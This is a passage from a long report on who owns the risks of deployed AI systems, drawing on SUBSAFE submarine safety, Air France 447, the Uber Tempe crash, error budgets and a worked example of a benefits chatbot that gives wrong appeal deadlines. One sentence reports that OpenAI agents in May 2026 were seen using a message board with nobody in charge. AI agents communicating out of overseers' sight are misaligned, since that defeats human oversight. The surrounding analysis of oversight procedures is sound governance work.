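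These studies agree on many points, and their findings about reorganizations fit what later happened at OpenAI. But the samples are small, and frustrated employees may be more willing to talk to researchers. The interviewers mostly heard one side, so a sensible rejection of a mistaken objection could look like a lack of authority in the transcripts. They also did not measure whether products became safer when an ethics owner had more power. *No One to Blame* brings the interviews up to 2026, but it has the same limitation.

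### Surveys of who owns AI risk

McKinsey surveyed 1,491 people in 101 countries for *The State of AI* (March 2025). Among respondents whose organizations used AI, 28 percent said the chief executive was responsible for overseeing AI governance, and 17 percent said the board was. Respondents named two leaders on average.

A respondent to the McKinsey survey who names the chief executive may mean that the chief executive reviews every serious fault, or simply that the chief executive is responsible for everything. Respondents might know only part of their organizations, and nobody checked whether the leaders they named would have agreed. The average of two leaders could mean that an owner and a monitor sensibly divide the work, or that two executives each think the other is handling it. McKinsey also sells advice on organizing for AI, which is a reason not to rely on the survey's finding that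 oversight by the chief executive was associated with higher self-reported profits from AI, though it does not make the numbers wrong.

### The moral crumple zone

The strongest objection to naming an owner is that the organization may be choosing whom to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

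One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. Elish argues that attention to their errors obscured automation's role, which was to leave pilots with little practice at flying by hand and then return control to them at the worst moment.

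In 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager at the time. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone and named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticized Uber's weak safety procedures and poor supervision of its operators.

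Vasquez, the operator, could probably have prevented the death by braking in time. But people are bad at watching a machine they almost never have to correct, and someone at Uber could have predicted this. Nobody there had the specific job of predicting it, and prosecuting someone for that failure was much harder than prosecuting Vasquez.

Elish wrote about people at the controls, but an owner higher up can end up in the same position. Suppose the benefits department names a safety owner who cannot pause the assistant or make the vendor repair it. When newspapers discover the assistant's wrong answers, the department can dismiss that person and say it has acted. Its executives may then feel less pressure to fix the assistant than if they had named no owner.

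### Giving owners authority to match

Security chiefs have particular reason to worry about who is responsible for AI systems, because other departments can connect an AI agent to company data in an afternoon, sometimes without asking, and the security chief may have to explain the resulting leak. Two American cases had already made them nervous. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach. In 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, over statements about its defenses.

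Neither case quite justifies the fear. The jury convicted Sullivan for his own part in a cover-up, not for failing to stop someone else's system. A judge dismissed most of the claims against SolarWinds and Brown in 2024, and the commission dropped the rest in November 2025. Still, security chiefs can lose their jobs and reputations without losing in court, and spending two years as a defendant, as Brown did, is itself a punishment.

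A common proposal is to give the people accountable for AI systems matching authority over them. Security teams often control the credentials an AI agent needs, so a company could require the security chief's approval before any agent gets them. An executive who overrules a refusal can accept the risk in writing and be accountable for the outcome. The British rules for senior bankers add a safeguard by penalizing managers only for failing to take reasonable steps. Under that standard, a security chief who objected in writing and was overruled would have a good defense.

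Giving an owner more authority can make them too cautious if they answer only for harm. Suppose a system would bring benefits worth 100 and has a 2 percent chance of causing damage worth 1,000. The expected damage is 20, so the organization gains 80 on average by using it. An owner who is blamed for the damage but gets no credit for the benefits would refuse to approve the system, even if the benefits were ten times as large. The organization can reduce this bias by holding the owner accountable for how they decide, including whether they considered the benefits lost through delay.

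Even when a role is well matched on paper, its owner may be unable to use its authority without serious harm to their career. An executive could test whether the authority is real by asking when the owner last stopped something and how that affected the owner's career. If the owner has never stopped anything, they may lack real authority, or the systems may all have been safe. The executive would then have to look at a few of the approvals and ask what would have led the owner to refuse.

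## Procedures that keep a recurring fault visible

An owner with authority can still get used to a fault. Lawrence Mulloy had the power to forbid shuttle launches, and he waived his own prohibition six times in a row. The US Navy's submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, leaves less to one person's judgment by setting in advance what counts as proof and who has to agree. Software companies have done something similar by agreeing on how many failures to allow. The owner of an AI system can adapt both methods, although a chatbot is harder to inspect than submarine hardware.

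### Submarine safety after the Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy believes that a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told a House committee that workers at Thresher's last shipyard visit had tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 silver-brazed joints with ultrasound, then a new technique, and found 14 percent substandard. At that rate, more than 400 joints could have been bad. The yard did the tests only on condition that they did not delay the vessel, and Thresher went to sea despite the results.

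The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after the sinking. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, explains in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that its scope is deliberately narrow. It covers only whether the hull stays watertight and whether the crew can recover from flooding. Other programs handle fire, weapons and the reactor. Leveson argues that limiting the extra rigor this way makes the program easier to accept and carry out.

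Within that scope, the Navy certifies a submarine only on "objective quality evidence", meaning facts from observations, measurements or tests that someone else can verify. Even a perfect weld does not count without a record. The Navy also rejects calculated probabilities of failure, because they can rarely be verified. Mulloy's launch reviews relied on such a calculation, the maximum possible O-ring erosion, and on the survival of earlier flights.

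Three separate groups share control. Program managers answer for cost and schedule, but may choose only from designs that an independent technical authority has approved. A safety and quality office audits both. Any of the three can stop a certification until someone resolves the problem, and the official who signs it must first discuss any dissent. NASA borrowed the idea of a technical authority after the Columbia accident, but its chief engineer could not stop the 2006 launch he opposed.

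The technical authority can waive a requirement, but Sullivan described waivers as exceptions. The shuttle program, by contrast, had more than 3,000 waivers for just over 4,000 critical components, according to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011). Nobody can keep 3,000 exceptions in mind, so a waiver for a dangerous fault looks much like one for a trivial fault.

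Whenever someone works on a critical part, the people who authorize, perform and check the work also have to sign for it, and the part counts as uncertified until they show that they have restored it. The equivalent for an AI system would be to treat every model update as work on a critical part, so that approval lapses until someone has tested the new version.

### How good is SUBSAFE's record?

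The Navy has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine, as the US military's media service reported in April (DVIDS, 2026). Between 1915 and 1963 it lost 16 submarines outside combat by Sullivan's count, or 15 by Leveson's. Submarines improved a great deal over that period, so the years after the Second World War make a fairer comparison. Leveson lists three losses between the end of the war and 1963, including Thresher. If a loss had been equally likely in every year from 1945 to 2026, the chance of all three falling in the first 18 years would be about 1 percent.

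That calculation leaves out USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. Scorpion was not certified, because the Navy had shortened its overhaul and deferred the SUBSAFE inspections to get it back to sea. But Leveson considers an exploding torpedo the most likely cause, and Sullivan said SUBSAFE would not have prevented the loss, so the sinking is not proof of what happens without the program.

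A better test came in 2005, when the 26-year-old USS San Francisco crashed head-on into an underwater mountain. One sailor died, but the hull did not flood, and the submarine surfaced and returned to port under its own power. But the record doesn't show how much the procedures contributed and how much the engineering did, because after Thresher the Navy also redesigned the system that blows water out of the ballast tanks and let crews close flooding valves from a central panel.

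By the mid-1980s, about 20 years after the loss of Thresher, SUBSAFE had developed the kind of lapses it was created to prevent. Audits were finding discrepancies, and several components had failed in ways that raised doubts about the quality of the work. A senior review group, spurred by the Challenger accident, found complacency "fostered by past success" and staff who had begun to treat standards as goals. Until then, the Navy had audited individual submarines but not the organizations that maintained them. Afterward, it began auditing every level, including headquarters.

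About 80 percent of a typical audit team now comes from other SUBSAFE facilities, so auditors know the work and take ideas back to their own facilities. The Navy also uses annual training to remind staff why the program exists, playing them a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) describes how the Navy follows up on faults. In June 2023, a squadron rated USS New Hampshire's SUBSAFE program below standard and listed six deficiencies. The crew had 15 days to report on the two that affected certification and 60 days to report on the others, and met both deadlines. Before a submarine dives, the ship's and squadron's quality officers go through a checklist to confirm that no urgent correction is outstanding.

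At headquarters level, auditors made 15 recommendations to the attack submarine office in 2024 and 2025, and the office had closed 14 by April 2026. For the one still open, which concerned badly kept records, the office said the correction was 75 percent complete and received an extension to May 31, 2026. An open item with a cause, a named office and a new date is much harder to forget than one marked "ongoing". The inspectors' evaluation shows that the procedure can work as written. However, they looked at only three submarines, chosen partly because they were in port, and read four maintenance work packages, so they could not establish that it always works.

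### Organizations with few accidents

Researchers have looked for similar habits in other dangerous work. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that this research began at the University of California, Berkeley, in the mid-1980s. She and her colleagues studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and electricity grids, which they called high-reliability organizations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes Scott Sagan's summary of their modestly optimistic assumption that a well-designed organization can compensate for the weaknesses of the people in it.

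Two of the practices they described directly concern ownership. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Anyone who notices a problem also owns it until they solve it or someone able to solve it takes over. The second rule would have helped at OpenAI in May 2026, when a team saw agents using a message board and nobody with authority seems to have taken charge.

According to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), the Berkeley group started with organizations that "seemed to behave very reliably". Its studies therefore have the opposite problem from accident inquiries, which start with failures. A researcher who studies only successes may find that sailors can abort landings, but not learn whether carriers with more accidents had the same rule. After a government review recommended these principles to Queensland's mines, the University of Queensland's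 *What do we really know about HROs?* examined what evidence there was that adopting them had made anyone safer.

Dulac and colleagues doubt that the organizations were especially safe. Carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other risky activities. The researchers who studied carriers also did so in peacetime, when a captain could easily delay flying in bad weather, and the crews they watched understood their technology almost completely. A company racing to release a language model can't delay as easily and doesn't understand its technology as well.

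Leveson cites a comparison by Kjellan that largely avoids the selection problem, because it matched safe companies with unsafe ones that were similar in other respects. Top management's concern about safety was the best predictor of which companies were safe, followed by an effective system for recording and sharing safety information. The two are hard to separate, since managers may well build good records because they care about safety, but the result is still a better reason to keep a proper fault log than the habits of successful carriers.

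The carrier rule is still worth copying because it lets a junior sailor stop a landing but not order one. An AI team could likewise let many people pause a system and only a few restart it. This suits cases where pausing is safe. But switching off an assistant may send thousands of people to a telephone line that cannot handle the calls, so someone has to plan for the pause.

### Error budgets

Companies that run large websites often have to decide whether to release new features or repair old faults. They can settle this with an error budget, which is a limit on failures set in advance. The team chooses a target, such as successfully answering 99.9 percent of requests, and the budget is the remaining 0.1 percent. Under *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a sample policy from Google, a service with that target and a million requests in four weeks may fail 1,000 times.

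If the service fails more often than its target allows, the team halts all releases except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent faults until the service is back within the target. A single incident that accounts for more than 20 percent of the failures the target allows requires a written review and at least one top-priority repair. Disputes go to the chief technology officer, and the policy has a set review date. An account published by the computing association USENIX (2015) calls the monitoring software a "neutral third party", since neither the developers nor the people who keep the service running count the failures.

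This is attractive because the argument about how much failure is tolerable happens before anyone has a release to defend. Thurgood also anticipates a common excuse, that another team's service caused the failures. In that case, the first team may go back to building features only if the other team has frozen its own releases to fix the failures. A government agency could write the same condition into its contract with an AI vendor.

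Enforcing the release freeze is harder. One bad outage can use up a month's budget in a day, and Google Cloud (2018) concedes that freezing releases for the following month may not be acceptable in practice, but recommends at least slowing them drastically. If managers make an exception every time the freeze is inconvenient, teams can exceed the budget indefinitely, as they could under a waiver with no expiry date.

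Error budgets work badly for rare, severe harms. They count every failure equally, so an answer that leads someone into a dangerous drug interaction uses no more of the budget than a timeout. Weighting severe failures more heavily helps, but someone still has to notice them in time. If an assistant gives one lethal answer per million chats and handles 20,000 chats a week, it will give about one a year, and the team would stay within its budget until someone died. By the rule of three, the team would also need about three million chats without a lethal answer, or nearly three years of use, to show that the rate was no higher than one in a million.

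A freeze also leaves the current version running. That makes sense for a website, where changes cause about 70 percent of outages by Thurgood's estimate. But if the latest release is giving harmful answers, the team needs to withdraw it or switch off the affected function. Error budgets therefore suit frequent, minor and reversible faults. Severe faults need a limit that triggers a stop, and tests that look for them before the public encounters them.

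### A baseline that stays put

Another benefits agency might have an assistant that handles 20,000 chats a week and misstates the deadline for appealing a decision in 0.4 percent of them, misinforming 80 people. A new release raises the rate to 0.6 percent, or 120 people, and the next raises it to 0.9 percent, or 180 people. The agency allows a release to be at most 0.3 percentage points worse than the one before, so both pass, although the number of people misinformed has more than doubled. If the agency compared each release with the original 0.4 percent instead, the last one would be 0.5 points worse and would fail.

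Medical statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. In one simulation, a manufacturer proposed a series of updates, each slightly worse on one measure of accuracy and better by half as much on another. When the approval rule compared each update only with the last one approved, the software ended up significantly worse on both measures.

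Comparing every update only with the first version also has a weakness, because an update can undo years of improvement and still beat the original. In a second simulation, where the software improved for a while and then alternately got worse and better, this rule performed about as badly as approving everything. In the benefits agency, if a later release cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, another could quadruple it and still match the first release. Feng and colleagues controlled the decline by testing each update against all previously approved versions. Testing against all approved versions was slower to approve large improvements, and the simulations assumed that the patients stayed the same. An agency could keep a fixed limit that no release may exceed and also compare each release with the best one so far.

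The fixed baseline also makes the drift easier to detect statistically. At the usual 5 percent significance level, the agency would need to grade about 19,500 chats from each release to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise from 0.4 to 0.6 percent, and about 13,000 from each for the rise from 0.6 to 0.9 percent. It would need only about 4,000 from each to detect the full rise from 0.4 to 0.9 percent. An agency that compares neighboring releases is looking for smaller differences and will usually miss them.

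Merely finding the fault takes less work. By the rule of three, a reviewer who reads about 750 randomly chosen chats (3 divided by the fault rate of 0.004) has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong deadline. At two minutes each, that takes 25 hours. An owner with two hours a week could read 60 chats and would have a 21 percent chance of seeing one that week.

The owner can avoid most of this effort by sampling only chats about appeals. If the week has 2,000 of these, the 80 errors are 4 percent of them, and reading about 75 gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error. Reading about 380 from each release would distinguish the original from the third. This requires identifying the appeals chats, including those in which the claimant never used the word "appeal".

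### The procedure at work

When the owner first finds the fault, they log it against the requirement that every deadline be correct, and they record the measured rate of 0.4 percent and how they measured it. If the log gave 0.4 percent as the standard, the agency would be accepting 80 misinformed people a week without anyone having decided to. The entry keeps the same ID number through every later release, so nobody can close it and open a new one at 0.6 percent.

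The owner then classifies the fault by how it could harm a claimant. Someone who misses the deadline may lose the right to appeal, so the fault belongs in the most serious category even though the answer is polite and the rate is low. If one in ten misinformed claimants misses a deadline as a result, that is eight people a week and more than 400 a year. The agency should define the categories before launch, as OpenAI now plans to do for its models' behavior, because a product team with a release due will tend to judge a fault to be minor.

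Next, the owner names one person and a date. The product manager has until the end of the month to make the assistant take deadlines from a table that the agency's lawyers maintain, instead of composing them. Until then the assistant does not meet its requirement, so it needs a waiver. The owner grants one for 30 days, on condition that the assistant tells people to check the date on their decision letter. The waiver ends early if the measured rate goes above 0.4 percent or the vendor changes the model. Because of the last condition, the waiver ends when the second release arrives, and nobody has to grade 39,000 chats to prove that the rate has risen.

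Once the waiver has ended, the product manager must show that the assistant is safe enough to keep answering questions about deadlines. An absence of complaints is poor evidence, because someone given the wrong date does not know it is wrong. A sample of 750 appeals chats without an error would be better evidence, since it would indicate an error rate below about 0.4 percent of such chats, or eight people a week. If the product manager cannot produce that evidence, the assistant stops giving deadlines and refers people to their letters, while the rest of the service continues.

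Suppose the product manager objects that this will send 2,000 more calls a week to a phone line that already has hour-long waits. The objection is reasonable, since claimants who give up on the phone may miss deadlines too. The owner records both opinions, who holds each, and what evidence would change each person's mind. The owner then refers the dispute to a senior official who is not responsible for the launch date or the savings from the service, such as the head of appeals. That official has five working days to decide, and the assistant gives no deadlines in the meantime. Without this default, a senior colleague could prolong the fault by not replying.

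When the product manager reports that the lookup table works, someone who did not build it checks a new sample, because the table may be right for housing benefit and wrong for disability benefit. Leveson recommends checking whether a remedy worked as well as whether someone carried it out, so the owner keeps the entry open through the next two releases. The owner also has staff contact the people who already received wrong dates, because the repair does not help them.

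The procedure depends on the owner having the logs, enough time, access to the vendor and the authority to stop the assistant.

| Step | What happens when something is missing |
|---|---|
| Log the fault against a fixed baseline | Without logs, the owner counts complaints and misses most errors. Without time, the owner reads too few chats to find any. |
| Classify its severity | Without logs, nobody can tell what claimants were told, and the product team's guess prevails. Without time, every fault gets the default category. |
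| Name a person and a date | Without vendor access, the named person can only forward emails to a help desk. |
| Give the waiver an expiry | Without notice from the vendor, the waiver outlives the model it covered. Without stop authority, the date passes and nothing changes. |
| Require proof to continue | Without time, the owner accepts the vendor's summary. Without stop authority, failing to produce proof costs nothing. |
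| Record dissent | Without logs, the dissenter has only an opinion to set against a favorable dashboard. |
| Escalate outside the delivery chain | Without stop authority, claimants keep getting wrong dates while the official decides. |
| Verify the fix | Without vendor access, the owner cannot tell whether the vendor cured the cause or trained the model on the test questions. Without logs, staff cannot find the people to contact. |

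An owner has to see what the assistant tells people to know when to stop it. If the owner has logs but no authority to stop the assistant, they can at least prove the fault to someone with that authority.

### Bottlenecks and false alarms

When permission expires, work can stall until the owner renews it. According to GAO, US attack submarines lost more than 15,000 operational days over ten years to late maintenance and idle time, at a cost of about $3.4 billion. Some sat at the pier because they were no longer certified for normal operations and no shipyard could take them. The rule that kept them there may have been right, but the Navy had not provided enough shipyard capacity to support it. An agency that lets waivers expire without giving the owner time to review them will have the same problem, and its managers will soon start renewing waivers automatically.

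SUBSAFE suggests a way to reduce delay. Its program managers can choose freely among designs the technical authority has already approved, so they do not ask permission for every decision. An AI owner could likewise approve certain changes in advance, such as new opening hours, and reserve the full procedure for faults that could harm someone's finances, health or legal rights. The owner also needs a deputy and a deadline. Some delay will remain, and the agency should accept it for severe faults.

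False alarms are a harder problem because they become more frequent as an owner monitors more faults. Suppose an owner grades 750 random chats a week, and 0.4 percent of chats normally give a wrong deadline, an average of three a week. An alarm set at six errors would go off by chance in about 8 percent of weeks. If the owner monitors 20 such faults, at least one false alarm will go off in about 83 percent of weeks. Raising the threshold to nine errors cuts that to about 7 percent, but each alarm would then catch a real rise to 0.9 percent in only a quarter of weeks instead of two-thirds.

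Every threshold involves this trade-off, but more data per fault reduces it. The owner can combine several weeks of data before deciding, or sample only appeals chats. Minor faults can go into the log for a monthly review without interrupting anyone. Leveson lists investigating and reducing spurious alarms among the duties an organization should assign, and an AI owner who neglects this duty will eventually start ignoring the alarms.

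### When the owner drifts too

Even with a procedure in place, an owner can renew the same waiver every month, much as Mulloy did before each flight. The simplest protection is to print the number of previous renewals on the form and let the owner grant only the first. Someone outside the delivery chain would decide on a second renewal, because that person did not originally approve the fault and has less reason to defend the decision.

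Rotating owners brings in people who are not yet used to the fault. A newcomer may ask why staff correct 80 deadlines by hand each week, something everyone else has stopped noticing. But the newcomer also knows less about the system and may believe a colleague who says the system has always done that. An overlap of a month or two between the old and new owners would help, as would a written baseline that the new owner cannot quietly reset. The case for rotation rests more on common sense than on evidence, and SUBSAFE relies more on training and audits.

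The evidence for outside audits is stronger, since they exposed the Navy's complacency in the 1980s, after the Navy had given the auditors their own office and a wider task. Leveson adds that auditors must have equal standing with the managers they audit. An agency could exchange auditors with another that runs a similar assistant, which would be cheaper than hiring a firm and would spread knowledge of the vendor's faults. The auditors should draw their own sample of chats, because an owner whose standards have slipped will write reassuring summaries in good faith. They should also ask the product teams what they still check themselves, in case the teams have become less careful because an owner exists.

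A second independent reviewer is useful only if that reviewer and the owner can fail in different ways. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner flying out of Miami that lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had made the same mistake on each one, leaving the O-rings off the new oil plugs. The second reviewer should therefore grade a separate sample of chats and write down a conclusion before seeing the owner's. A small agency probably needs this second review only when a severe fault comes up for a second waiver, since the owner has already judged the fault acceptable once.
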